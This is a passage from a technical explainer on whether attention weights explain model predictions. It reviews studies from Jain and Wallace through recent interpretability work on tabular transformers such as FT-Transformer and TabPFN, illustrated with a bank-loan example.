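Jain and Wallace then changed only the attention weights in each trained network. They shuffled the weights at random, and also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the network's output was 0.01 in both cases.

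"Attention is not Explanation" used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how far apart two sets of attention weights were. It runs from 0 for identical weights to 0.69 for weights on entirely different words. For many texts, alternative weights with a divergence close to the maximum gave almost the same prediction. Hospital summaries of patients with diabetes were an exception, because a few words in them clearly indicate the disease, and moving weight away from those words changed the prediction.

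Jain and Wallace acknowledge that neither the gradient nor deletion is a ground truth, and that large numbers of unimportant words may lower the correlations. They also grant that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation.

### Removing the largest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asked the less demanding question of whether the weights correctly rank the inputs to the attention layer, even if those inputs are already mixtures of words. Their networks classified questions by topic and reviews by rating. The main design applied attention to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences.

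In "Is Attention Interpretable?" (2019), Serrano and Smith tested text classifiers by setting one sentence's attention weight to zero, rescaling the others and running the rest of the network again. Zeroing the largest weight nearly always changed the output more than zeroing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of test cases, depending on the dataset, neither changed the predicted class.

Serrano and Smith suggest that several sentences often contain the same evidence. If every sentence in a question points to "sports", each sentence's value is close to the average, so by the deletion formula removing any one of them makes little difference.

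They also ran a deletion test, removing items one at a time until the predicted class changed. Ranking the items by attention usually required fewer removals than a random order, but ranking them by the gradient of the output with respect to each attention weight often required far fewer still. For 10 of the 16 models that mixed words before the attention layer, the gradient ranking required fewer removals than attention in more than half of the test cases. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy indicator of importance, which seems a fair summary of both findings.

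### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights. The average IMDb review has 179 words, so the search could adjust 179 weights to reproduce one prediction. It also chose new weights separately for each review, without evidence that any network would compute them.

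They therefore trained a second network to copy the predictions of the first while using different weights. For each text, its training minimised

difference in predictions − λ × difference in weights

where a larger λ favours more unusual weights. On IMDb, one such network had an F1 score of 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original, and an average divergence of 0.405 from its weights. Accurate networks with quite different attention weights therefore do exist, but the differences were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace found.

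Another test replaced the learned attention weights with equal ones during training. On news articles, the F1 score barely changed, from 0.964 to 0.960. On the diabetes summaries, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that attention can't explain much on a task that models can do without it, and dropped the news datasets from their later tests.

They also checked whether the original weights contained useful information. To do this, they gave the weights to a simple network that processed each word separately:

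| Weights given to the simple network | F1 on IMDb |
|---|---|
| Equal | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.888 |
| From the original BiLSTM | 0.905 |
| From the network trained to use different weights | 0.700 |

Another network could use the original weights to find informative words, so the weights were clearly not arbitrary. But this tells us more about the reviews than about the BiLSTM, whose weights apply to vectors that already mix several words. The weights could therefore identify informative words without showing which words led to the BiLSTM's prediction.

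The last row of the table supports both sides. Wiegreffe and Pinter read it as evidence that the alternative weights are not an equally good explanation. But the network that produced those weights had an F1 of 0.905, so an accurate network can evidently have weights that are a worse guide to the informative words than equal weights are. Such weights may be rare, because ordinary training doesn't favor them.

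Much of the remaining disagreement is about what people want from an explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that attention may provide a plausible account of a prediction even when others are possible. Such an account wouldn't satisfy an auditor who needs to know why the bank's model refused our nurse.

### Exact formulas for a small transformer

Five years later, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, compared attention with other explanations mathematically. They studied a transformer with one attention layer whose output is a weighted sum of the entries of the [CLS] result. With a single head, the prediction is

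f = W Σ a_t v_t

where W holds the output weights, and a_t and v_t are the attention weight and value vector of token t. The gradient with respect to that token's starting vector is

a_t W_vᵀ Wᵀ + (a_t / √d) W (v_t − Σ a_s v_s) W_kᵀ q

where W_v and W_k are the matrices that produce values and keys, q is the query of [CLS], and d is its length. The part before the plus sign is the effect of changing the token's value while its weight stays fixed. The part after it is the effect of changing the weight, and it depends on how far the token's value is from the average, as in the deletion example.

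Both parts contain a_t, which helps explain why attention and gradients are correlated at all. They also contain W and the value matrix or value vectors, which an attention map omits. If W v_t = 0, the token's value vector adds nothing to the output layer's result, however much attention the token gets.

For long texts, they show that LIME's score for a word that occurs once is approximately

(3/2) W (a_t v_t − a_h v_h)

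where a_h and v_h belong to the placeholder that LIME puts in the word's place. A word scores close to zero if the placeholder would have contributed about as much. The placeholder is a baseline value, so LIME's scores depend on the choice of baseline here just as they do for a loan table. The approximation needs long texts, so we shouldn't expect it to be accurate for four columns.

The small transformer also has no feed-forward network and doesn't add attention's output to the original tokens. Lopardo and colleagues still conclude that LIME and gradient methods can provide more useful information than attention weights. But in slides of the same title, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2025) don't clearly recommend one method over the others.

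The slides also include a counting task, in which a transformer has to report how often each letter occurs in a sequence. Training can lead to two different solutions. In one, matching letters give each other larger weights. In the other, every letter gives itself a weight of about 0.4 and each other position about 0.07, whether or not the letters match, so the attention map shows almost nothing about how the network counts.

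### From texts to tables

The mixing that lowered Jain and Wallace's correlations happened before the attention layer. FT-Transformer makes a separate token for each column and does no mixing before its first layer, so its first-layer attention weights refer to single columns. This makes a one-layer FT-Transformer more like the simple network, which had a correlation of about 0.65. In later layers, the tokens are mixtures of columns, so the weights no longer refer to single columns.

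A table also leaves less room for alternative weights than a 179-word review, but it still leaves some. Our four columns and [CLS] have five weights, which must add up to 1, so four of them can vary freely. Keeping a single output number fixed reduces the degrees of freedom to three. Softmax makes all five weights positive, so there is always some room to change them. How far they can move depends on the value vectors.

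Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection applies here too, because a real network has to compute suitable weights for every applicant. But attention can be misleading even when nobody has searched for unusual weights. When Uçar and Hajiramezanali retrained TabNet on their artificial table, three of the ten networks ranked a noise column above a column they must have used, and all three were almost perfectly accurate.

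In a table, a column with a large attention weight may also contribute nearly the same amount to every prediction. Only some reviews contain the word "waste", but every applicant has an income. In FT-Transformer, a numerical token is *b* + *x* · *w*, so the part of its value vector that comes from the bias *b* is the same for everyone. Suppose income's value is 5 + 0.1x and debt's is 2x, where x is each column's preprocessed input, and their attention weights are 0.8 and 0.2 for all applicants. Raising x by one unit changes the output by 0.08 for income and 0.4 for debt. Most of income's contribution is the constant 0.8 × 5 = 4, which can't explain why the bank refused one applicant and accepted another.

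The test with equal weights would be easy to repeat on tables. A network with equal attention weights can still ignore a column by giving it a small value vector, and the earlier network for a·b + c predicted perfectly with equal weights throughout. If a bank trained FT-Transformer with equal weights and lost no accuracy, it would have little reason to expect the learned weights to explain much.

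### Attention rollout

Several methods try to repair attention maps instead of abandoning them. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, dealt with the mixing of tokens across layers. Their attention rollout works in three steps:

1. Average the attention maps over the heads in each layer, giving a map A.
2. Replace it with 0.5 A + 0.5 I. Here I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and stands for the information each token keeps from the previous layer.
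3. Multiply the resulting maps from the last layer back to the first.

Suppose a two-layer network has tokens for income, debt and [CLS]. In the first layer, the income token gives 0.8 of its attention to debt and 0.2 to itself, while the other two tokens attend only to themselves. In the second layer, [CLS] gives 0.8 of its attention to the income token and 0.2 to itself. Someone who looked only at the second layer's map might conclude that debt doesn't matter.

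After the second step, the first layer's income token consists of 0.6 income and 0.4 debt, and the second layer's [CLS] row gives 0.4 to the income token and 0.6 to [CLS]. Multiplying the maps gives income a score of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 and debt 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Rollout therefore captures debt's contribution to [CLS] through the income token.

Abnar and Zuidema's other method, attention flow, treats attention weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates the maximum flow between an input token and one in a later layer. In their tests on text, both methods matched gradients and the effect of blanking out words more closely than raw attention did. Lopardo and colleagues mention a 2021 proof by Ethayarajh and Jurafsky that raw attention weights can't be Shapley values, but attention flows can be, at least within a layer. However, those Shapley values divide up the amount of flow, not the model's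 prediction.

Rollout still ignores value vectors, feed-forward networks and the sign of each contribution. It also assumes an equal split between attention and the skip connection, which carries each token's representation forward from the previous layer. *AttCAT* (Qiang, Pan and colleagues, 2022) cites a finding that in BERT, a widely used language model, information travels through the skip connection about three times as often as through attention.

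*Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses rollout to study how information passes between the features of a regression model. It applies words such as "influence" only to the rollout calculation, not to the exact changes in the network's hidden vectors.

### Attention maps over images

A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches and makes a token for each one. The [CLS] row of an attention map has one weight per patch, and a researcher can lay these weights over the picture as a heat map. *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) recounts that researchers also extended rollout, which combines the attention maps of all the layers, from text to vision models.

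A rollout map looks like a saliency map, but it is the same for every class, whereas Grad-CAM makes a separate map for each. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) describes rollout as an estimate of how much each patch contributes to [CLS], regardless of which class scores highest. If a picture contains a cat and a dog, a bright patch on the dog may therefore reflect evidence against "tiger cat".

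An attention map over table columns is as ambiguous as one over an image, but it lacks a picture that would at least let the viewer see what the highlighted part contains.

### Including value vectors and gradients

A simple way to account for a token's content is to multiply its attention weight by the length of its value vector. Kobayashi and colleagues proposed this in 2020, as Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) note in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*. In the first example, this gives age a score of 0.09 and debt a score of 0.5, which are their actual contributions. But lengths have no sign, so two tokens with equal weights and opposite value vectors both get high scores even though they cancel out. In the example where income's value is 5 + 0.1x, the constant would also give income a high score for almost every applicant.

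Gradients reflect the direction of an effect and everything the network does after the attention layer. In Lopardo and colleagues' one-head transformer, multiplying an attention weight by the gradient of the prediction with respect to that weight gives a_t W v_t, exactly the token's contribution. This equality is not exact in a deep network, but it helps explain why gradient rankings did well in Serrano and Smith's tests.

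In every layer, AttCAT multiplies each token's vector by the gradient with respect to that vector and by the token's attention weight. It then averages over heads and sums over layers. The scores can be below zero. In "I do not like this movie", for instance, "not" scores 0.72 towards a prediction of negative sentiment and "like" scores −0.37.

Qiang and colleagues evaluated AttCAT on BERT with a deletion test on six text datasets, measuring the average fall in the predicted class's probability as they removed the top-scoring words. AttCAT had the largest fall on five of the six. On IMDb reviews, the results were:

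| Method | Average fall in probability |
|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.298 |
| Rollout | 0.331 |
| AttCAT without attention weights | 0.406 |
| AttCAT | 0.528 |

Gradients and token vectors did better than attention here, but adding attention weights improved the result further. Rollout did worse than raw attention on four of the six datasets, even though it agreed better with gradients in Abnar and Zuidema's tests. Qiang and colleagues attribute this to the deeper layers, where the weights are often almost equal, so multiplying by them blurs the differences between words.

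The comparison doesn't include SHAP or integrated gradients, and Qiang and colleagues left images to future work. On the sixth dataset, which contains pairs of questions, AttCAT produced a slightly smaller fall than raw attention (0.139 against 0.143).

### Attention inside Shapley values

*Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) compares an attention-based method with SHAP. The method multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, with negative gradients set to zero, and averages the results over heads and layers. It then calculates Shapley values using these averages, instead of the model's prediction, as the payoff.

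In Eggen and colleagues' most successful version, the payoff for a set of words is the sum of the words' entries in the [CLS] row. Each word then contributes the same amount regardless of which other words are present, so its Shapley value is just its own entry, up to a constant factor, as they acknowledge. The Shapley formula therefore does not change the ranking, and any improvement over raw attention must come from the gradients and the choice of the [CLS] row.

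They tested the scores on BERT models by masking the highest-scoring words and averaging the fall in the predicted probability:

| Method | Film-review sentences (SST-2) | Full film reviews (IMDb) | News articles (AG News) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attention weights, added up | 0.072 | 0.046 | 0.030 |
| [CLS] row | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.087 |
| [CLS] row with gradients | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.144 |
| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.156 |

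Using only the [CLS] row roughly doubled or tripled the scores, which supports the suspicion that column sums contributed to SAINT's poor results on Adult. Adding gradients brought the scores close to SHAP's and required one forward and one backward pass through the network.

The large lead over SHAP on IMDb calls for some caution. SHAP preserved the prediction better on those reviews in a companion test that kept only the top-scoring words. On short sentences, where Eggen and colleagues could calculate exact Shapley values of the model's own output, these values scored 0.301, compared with 0.216 for SHAP and 0.209 for the [CLS] method.

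A preliminary check on a few sentences also compared attention with Shapley interaction values. Raw attention weights between two words correlated only weakly and inconsistently with how strongly the words interacted. Gradients with respect to those weights correlated better.

For images, Eggen and colleagues measured how sensitive a vision transformer's class score was to a concept, using a direction in the model's hidden vectors that separates pictures of that concept from others. They weighted each patch's sensitivity by the attention it receives from [CLS]. They tested whether the association between concept and class was statistically significant but didn't use a deletion test, so the evidence for images is harder to compare with the results on text.

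### Can a transformer add up its inputs?

Leemann and colleagues go further and question attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP when the model is a transformer. (Leemann also co-wrote the survey of tabular deep learning by Borisov and colleagues.) An additive model gives every input a score and adds the scores up:

F = c + w₁(t₁) + w₂(t₂) + … + w_n(t_n)

where c is a constant and w_i(t_i) is the score of token t_i in position i. LIME fits a model of this kind, and people often interpret SHAP values in the same way, expecting the prediction to fall by a word's score if they remove the word. Leemann and colleagues prove that a transformer can't represent such a model for all texts up to a given length, apart from trivial cases.

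The proof uses texts that repeat a single word. For the text "perfect perfect perfect", the three value vectors are identical and each has a weight of 1/3, so their average is the same vector as for "perfect" alone. Everything after the attention layer therefore has the same input and output. An additive model's score would have to rise each time the word appears. The same reasoning applies to every further layer.

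The proof leaves out positional embeddings, the vectors that encode each word's position. Leemann and colleagues concede that these could in theory let a transformer distinguish texts of different lengths, but argue that learning the necessary correction for every possible text would be impractical.

Their experiments support this for language models. They used ten words to generate texts of varying lengths, made the true log odds a sum of word scores, and trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 on the texts with positional embeddings. Each repetition of "perfect" raised the true log odds by 1.5, but the transformers' outputs stayed almost constant. These test texts were very unlike the training texts, although fully connected networks still followed the correct pattern fairly well.

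As an alternative, they propose SLALOM, a simple model that gives each word two scores. A word's *value* is its effect on its own, and its *importance* determines its share when other words are present:

F = Σ a_i v_i, where a = softmax(s)

Here v_i is the word's value and s_i is its importance. In one film review, "the" had a positive value but very low importance, so other words easily outweighed it. Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten words and predicted the change in output. SLALOM's squared error was up to 70% lower than that of the next-best method.

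### Why the proof does not cover FT-Transformer

The theorem depends on inputs of different lengths and on repeating a token. A trained FT-Transformer always receives the same number of tokens, and each column has its own learned vectors. The bank can't give the network an applicant with three debt tokens and no age token, so the argument from repeated tokens doesn't apply.

We can build an additive FT-Transformer if we again leave out the normalisation steps. Setting the query matrix to zero makes every dot product zero, so [CLS] gives all five tokens a weight of 0.2. Each column's value vector holds that column's contribution in the same entry, and the value vector for [CLS] has a zero there. If age, income, job type and debt contribute 1, 2, 3 and 4, the head's output is 10/5 = 2. The network then multiplies this by 5 to recover the total of 10.

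This works for any linear effect of a numerical column and any set of scores for the categories of job type. A second layer is enough for curved effects, because the first layer's feed-forward network can apply a nonlinear function to each column's value separately and the second layer can add up the results. The practical objection about positional embeddings also doesn't apply, because the number of tokens never changes and the network only has to multiply by 5.

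The construction shows that an FT-Transformer can be additive, but training may not produce an additive one. How well a list of column scores describes a particular network still depends on how strongly the columns interact in that network.

The problem returns if we change the number of tokens. If we delete the debt token from the additive network, the other four tokens get weights of 0.25 and the output becomes 5 × 6/4 = 7.5 instead of 6, so debt appears to contribute 2.5 instead of 4. Replacing debt with a baseline value that contributes 0 keeps all five tokens and gives the correct output of 6. This is another reason to use baseline values in a deletion test on FT-Transformer.

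## Attention inside pretrained tabular models

FT-Transformer processes applicants one at a time, whereas TabPFN and its relatives take our nurse's data as input together with the bank's past applicants and their outcomes. Attention in these models can therefore link her to past applicants as well as linking her columns to each other.

### Attention between columns and between rows

The first TabPFN turned each row into a single token, so it had attention between applicants but no attention map across columns. Version 2 makes a token for every cell. *TabSwift* (2026) describes this kind of input as a grid of tokens, with the model alternating between column attention and row attention. Column attention works within one row, so the nurse's debt token can use information from her income token. Row attention works within one column, so her debt token can use information from past applicants'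 debt tokens.

The outcome has its own column, which holds the real outcomes of past applicants and a placeholder for the nurse. In the version *Weights & Caches* (2026) describes, the placeholder is the past applicants' average outcome. After the last layer, the network makes its prediction from the nurse's outcome token, which plays the same role as [CLS] in FT-Transformer. In row attention, tokens take information only from past applicants, so new applicants can't affect each other's predictions.

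We can read a column-attention map much as before, as showing how heavily the outcome token draws on each column. A row-attention map explains a prediction by pointing to other cases. It might show, for example, that the nurse's outcome token draws mainly on the row of a 31-year-old nurse who defaulted three years ago. A saliency map for an image classifier can't point to training cases in this way, because the classifier receives one picture at a time and what it learned from its training pictures is spread over its parameters.

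### Which past applicants matter

*Tabular Foundation Models for Weighted Regression and Classification* (2026) notes that in a single-layer network, a row-attention weight can serve as a measure of similarity between the new case and a past one. TabPFN v2 has 12 layers with six heads each. With five tokens per applicant, row attention would produce 360 lists of weights for the nurse, each with one weight for every past applicant.

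Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, used 49 classification tables to look for the row-attention weights that matter. In TabPFN v2, row attention suddenly becomes much sharper at layer 9 (counting from 0), where the largest weight averages 0.925. They tried to reproduce the network's predictions by having past cases vote on the outcome in proportion to their layer-9 weights. The resulting probabilities had an average correlation of 0.89 with the network's. When they made all the attention weights in that layer equal, accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.49, no better than always predicting the most common class.

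The intervention makes this much stronger evidence than a heat map alone, but the vote is still an approximation. Its match with the network's probabilities falls from 0.93 for two classes to 0.80 for ten, and it is on average 5 percentage points less accurate than the network. Biloš and colleagues wanted their rules to lose no more than 3 points. They say Mitra, a similar pretrained model, misses this standard with a gap of 4.5 points, yet they accept the vote for TabPFN v2, where it met all their criteria on 40 of the 49 tables.

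A past applicant with a large weight also needn't look similar to the nurse in the table. The best predictor of the layer-9 weights was the distance between the applicants' hidden vectors one layer earlier, and it explained only about half of the variation. A loan officer who looked up the applicant with the largest weight might not see why that weight was so large.

TabICL v2, a competing model that compresses each row into one vector early, is about as accurate as TabPFN v2. It has no sharp attention at any layer, and the voting rule gets an accuracy of only 0.470 on it. Its predictions almost perfectly match those of a rule that averages the final vectors of each class and assigns a new case to the class with the nearest average. This rule gets 0.854, compared with 0.864 for the network itself. A list of the most heavily weighted applicants would therefore be a reasonable summary of how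 TabPFN v2 reached a prediction but would be misleading for TabICL v2.

### A vote by design

Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes a network that ends in a vote of this kind. For classification, it computes the probabilities as

p = (1/H) Σ_h Σ_n α_n^(h) y_n

where H is the number of heads in the final step, α_n^(h) is the weight that head h puts on past applicant n, and y_n is a list with a 1 for that applicant's class and 0 for the others. TabPFN-3.5 also computes its class probabilities by attention over the past outcomes, according to Prior Labs.

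Suppose a single head spreads its weight over four past applicants. Two who repaid have weights of 0.5 and 0.15, and two who defaulted have 0.3 and 0.05. The nurse's predicted probability of default is then 0.3 + 0.05 = 0.35. Several of the usual objections to attention weights don't apply to this step, because the values are the outcomes themselves and no later layer can undo the result. We therefore know the size of each value and whether each applicant counts toward default or repayment.

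The weights still don't measure how the prediction would change without a particular past applicant. If we delete the defaulter with a weight of 0.3 and the other weights grow to fill the gap, the probability of default falls to 0.05/0.7 = 0.07. Deleting the first repayer raises it to 0.35/0.5 = 0.7. In the real network, the other weights would also change because earlier layers let the past applicants' vectors influence each other. The weights also don't show which columns made an applicant count as similar.

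Leave-one-out measures a past applicant's influence directly by removing the applicant, predicting again and recording the change in error. With 20,000 past applicants, this takes 20,000 extra runs. Benihaddadene, Bhan and colleagues (2026), in *TICDA*, estimate this influence from one run by fitting a linear model to the network's hidden row vectors and treating those vectors as fixed. They found that removing one row from a 4,096-row table changed the vectors by only about 0.5%, so the approximation is reasonable for large tables.

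On 38 tables, their scores had an average rank correlation with leave-one-out of 0.79 for TabDPT, another pretrained model, and 0.67 for TabICL v2. The 0.67 comes from a score based on how a row affects the linear model's fit to that same row. A score based on effects on other rows, which is closer to what the nurse would want to know, reached only 0.33. The same-row score was better suited to finding data errors. After the researchers gave 20% of the rows wrong labels, it identified them with an AUC of 0.89 on TabICL v2. The comparison didn't include attention weights, so it doesn't show how well row attention predicts the effect of removing a case.

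### Why a cell of the map may not be a column

FT-Transformer has one token per column, but most pretrained models don't. TabPFN v2 puts two columns in each token by default. In TabPFN-2.5 the match is looser still, as Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, explain for its regression model. The default preprocessing keeps each of the *d* original columns, adds a transformed copy of each, and adds one "fingerprint" column computed from the row. The network then puts three columns in each token and adds a token for the outcome, which makes

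⌈(2d + 1)/3⌉ + 1

tokens, where the brackets mean rounding up. Four numerical columns become nine, and nine columns become three tokens plus one for the outcome. The resulting map is four by four, so it looks as if it had one line for each original column, although none of its cells refers to a single one.

TabPFN-3 and TabPFN-3.5 first process each column separately to capture how its values are distributed. They then use column attention to compress each applicant into a single vector, and finally compare applicants with each other. Earlier versions alternated between the two kinds of attention, but Prior Labs changed the design because it was too computationally demanding on large tables. TabICL v2 has a similar structure, and *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) classifies both TabICL v2 and TabPFN-3 as "compress-first".

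The compression step still produces a column map, but it is harder to interpret. Each token combines a column with two others, so every column appears in three tokens. A weight on one token therefore doesn't show which of its three columns mattered. TabPFN-3.5 also uses eight [CLS] tokens to compress each row, which gives eight sets of weights where FT-Transformer has one.

By default, TabPFN-3.5 also makes eight predictions from reordered copies of the table and combines them. This helps because column order can affect the result. Biloš and colleagues found that reordering columns changed the accuracy of pretrained models by up to 8 percentage points on some tables. But column order also determines which columns share a token, so the second token may contain age and debt in one copy and income and job type in the next. Averaging the attention maps cell by cell would therefore mix weights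 for different columns.

TabICL adds a position code called RoPE, which rotates the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on a column's position. The attention weight between two columns can then depend on how far apart they are in the table. Although column order carries no information, RoPE helps the network distinguish columns with similar distributions. Suppose a table records the weights on the left and right sides of a balance. A network that treated the columns as an unordered set might represent "2 left, 5 right" and "5 left, 2 right" identically, although the balance tips in opposite directions.

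When Biloš and colleagues removed RoPE from TabICL v2, accuracy stayed essentially the same, because grouping columns also lets the network distinguish them. In the first TabICL, which doesn't group columns, removing RoPE lowered accuracy by about 15 points. Mitra uses neither grouping nor position codes and is about as accurate as the others, so an accurate pretrained model can have attention maps in which every cell refers to one column.

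### Evidence that attention finds the right columns

In *TabPFN-Wide*, Kolberg, Kreuer and colleagues (2025) dealt with the grouping problem before using attention as an importance score. They trained TabPFN v2 further on artificial tables with thousands of columns, and switched off the preprocessing that groups, adds or removes columns. Their score for a column is the attention weight from the outcome token to that column, averaged over all rows, heads and layers. It resembles the averaged [CLS] weights that Gorishniy and colleagues used for FT-Transformer.

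They tested the score on artificial tables with 50 rows and between 200 and 5,000 columns, of which only three, five or seven were informative, and counted how many of these appeared at the top of the ranking. Attention did about as well as the importance scores of a random forest. The test is demanding because a random ranking of 5,000 columns would almost never put the right five at the top. But the informative columns had no redundant copies, which makes the task easier than most real ones.

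Kolberg and colleagues searched the literature for the ten highest-scoring genes in each table of real cancer data. Nine of the ten for breast cancer had published links to that disease, compared with six for ovarian cancer, three for sarcoma and one for low-grade glioma, a brain tumour. These counts are hard to judge without a similar search for ten random genes, especially for a disease as well studied as breast cancer. The researchers advise caution in applying the scores to realistic biomedical data.

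The April 2026 study *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, by two researchers at TD Bank, followed attention through the layers of TabPFN. Its basic table had 1,500 training rows, two informative columns and six random ones. In an early layer, most of the attention went to the outcome token. In the middle layers it spread across the columns, and by the last layer it had concentrated on the two informative ones. SHAP also identified these two columns as the most important, and both methods ranked the same one higher. The pattern held when the researchers increased the number of columns to 512 or gave 35% of the rows the wrong label.

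Correlated columns made the ranking less clear. The researchers added nonlinear transformations of the two informative columns, up to 128 of them in a table of 512 columns. The model predicted equally well, but attention spread to the new columns, and the original two sometimes dropped out of the top two places. With eight such columns, one of the original two also dropped out of the top two by SHAP value. Both methods may be describing the network correctly, since it can use a transformed column in place of the original. But both would give the wrong answer to a bank that wanted to know which column causes defaults.

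Attention and SHAP can also easily agree when two columns matter and the rest are noise. An accurate network has to use the informative columns, so any method that finds what the network uses will rank them first. The study's evidence for attention is consistent but indirect, because the researchers never changed the attention to see whether the predictions changed.

### Removing heads from TabPFN-2.5

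Gupta, Kumar and colleagues did change it, in a June 2026 study of column attention in TabPFN-2.5. They used two kinds of intervention. Ablation removes the output of one part of the network and measures how much the prediction changes, which shows whether the network needs that part. Activation patching tests whether a part carries the information that makes the difference between two inputs. It works in three steps:

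1. Run the network on a normal input and save its internal values.
2. Run it again on a corrupted input, for example with one column shifted.
3. Repeat the corrupted run, but replace the values of one part with the saved ones, and see how far the prediction moves back.

The score for patching is

(patched − corrupted) / (normal − corrupted)

If the normal prediction is 5, the corrupted one 2 and the patched one 4.4, the part restores 80% of the difference.

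The regression model has 18 layers with three column-attention heads in each. One of the two tasks was y = a·b + c, the same formula for which we could build a network with completely flat attention. In the other, the target was the square of the sum of 50 columns. The measure of a head's selectivity was normalised entropy, which is 0 if a token puts all its weight on one other token and 1 if it spreads its weight evenly. With four tokens, weights of 0.94, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02 have a normalised entropy of 0.21.

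On the first task, two heads in the first layer had the same entropy of 0.22, so their heat maps would look equally concentrated. Removing one changed the predictions by 0.076 standard deviations, about five times the largest effect of removing either of the other heads in any layer. Removing the other had almost no effect. The same contrast appeared in the first layer on the second task, where their entropies were 0.24 and 0.22. A viewer with only the heat maps could not tell which head mattered.

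Patching produced yet another ranking of the heads. On the first task, the head that mattered most in the first layer restored the most at layer 6, by 0.228 standard deviations. One of the other heads restored just as much at layer 13. A head can carry useful information that the network also has elsewhere, so that patching it helps but removing it does little harm. This may also be why even the largest ablation effect was small.

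Gupta, Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that two artificial tasks aren't enough to show what these heads do in general. The most important head had its largest effect in the first layer on one task and in layer 16 on the other. They suggest the difference may reflect the tasks' complexity, but it could be peculiar to these two tasks. The finding about selectivity depends less on the number of tasks, because one clear counterexample shows that a concentrated attention map doesn't guarantee an effect.

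Another result from the study illustrates the grouping problem. On the first task, removing the first token alone reduced the prediction by up to 37%, the second by up to 39%, and the third by only 1%. The researchers identify these tokens with *a*, *b* and *c*, and conclude that the network can do without *c*. That would be surprising, since *c* accounts for half of the target's variance. But according to their description of the preprocessing, the three columns become seven, which the network then groups in threes. If the copies stay in order, each of the first two tokens contains a version of all three columns, and the third contains only the fingerprint. Removing the third token would then make little difference however much *c* mattered.

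### Weakening one column's messages

Zhao, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Alignment With Sparse Priors in Tabular Foundation Models*, used a gentler intervention on TabPFN v2. To test what passes between columns, they reduced a token's contribution to all the others by 10%, one layer at a time, and left the attention weights unchanged. They used 128 artificial tables, each with ten columns of which only one affected the target, and measured how strongly the prediction depended on each column before and after the change. Because TabPFN v2 groups columns in pairs, they treated each pair as a unit.

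Weakening the pair with the relevant column mainly changed the prediction's dependence on that pair. The effect was strongest in the last layer, for the rows the network was predicting, where it was 2.3 times as strong as for irrelevant pairs after adjusting for how closely each column was related to the target in the data. So column attention seems to carry information about particular columns, and more when the column matters. However, the direction of the effect didn't always match the column's relationship with the target, so the network is doing something more complicated than adding up the columns' messages. Zhao and colleagues also decline to treat concentrated attention as evidence of how the network works.

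An experiment with two small networks gives another reason to think that column attention helps to select columns. Both networks were trained on identical artificial tables, but one had a token per cell and the other a token per row. The network with cell tokens came much closer to the best possible predictions when only one of the ten columns mattered, but the two performed almost equally well when all ten did.

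### What probes can read from hidden vectors

A probe is a small model trained to recover some quantity from a network's hidden vectors. In *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026) probed TabPFN v2 on the formula z = a·b + c. A linear probe could recover the product a·b in the middle layers, but less well near the end. It could recover the answer z from layer 5 on, while the network's own output step could decode z only from about layer 8. The researchers conclude that TabPFN computes the product before adding *c*.

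The first half of that conclusion doesn't follow. Probes could also read *c* from the outcome token by layer 5. Since a·b = z − c, a linear probe that can read both z and *c* can get the product by subtraction, even if the network never computes it as a separate step. To show that the network uses the product, researchers would have to change it in the hidden vectors and check whether the prediction changes accordingly.

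In another experiment, researchers used probes to try to read the coefficients of a linear formula, such as the 3 and the 2 in 3x + 2y, from TabPFN's hidden vectors. The probes failed when the researchers pooled vectors from separate tables with different coefficients, but succeeded when all the examples were in one large table with an extra column showing which formula applied. The researchers suggest that the successful probes may only recognise which group a row belongs to. TabPFN seems to represent the same quantity differently depending on the table, so an analyst can't assume that a direction representing the importance of debt in one table will mean the same thing in another.

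Gupta, Kumar and colleagues had the same difficulty when they tried to steer TabPFN-2.5. They calculated the average difference between its hidden vectors on multiplicative and additive examples and added it to new cases. Adding it had almost no effect, even though they got similar average differences from separate samples.

Individual neurons are no easier to interpret. Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, compared the activity of TabPFN's neurons with diagnosis codes in hospital data and found that only a few responded selectively to particular diagnoses. *ConceptTracer* (2026), a tool for this kind of search, found that fewer than 1% of neurons were significantly linked to specific medical concepts. These are correlations, so they don't show that the network uses these neurons to make predictions.

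### Methods that need only predictions

An analyst can also use methods that work with any model and don't require examining the network's internals. *Interpretable Machine Learning for TabPFN* (Rundel, Kobialka and colleagues, 2024) adapts several of them. One is leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), which removes a column, retrains the model and measures how much worse it predicts. Retraining most models takes a lot of computation, but with TabPFN the analyst just runs the network again on a table without that column.

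The same shortcut works for Shapley values. Here v(S) can be the prediction of a model that has only the columns in S, both for past applicants and for the nurse. An ordinary model would need retraining for each of the 16 sets of loan columns, so analysts usually approximate it by filling in the missing values. TabPFN can run on each smaller table directly, which makes the choice of a baseline unnecessary. (Olsen and Christensen's conditional Shapley values rely on the same ability.)

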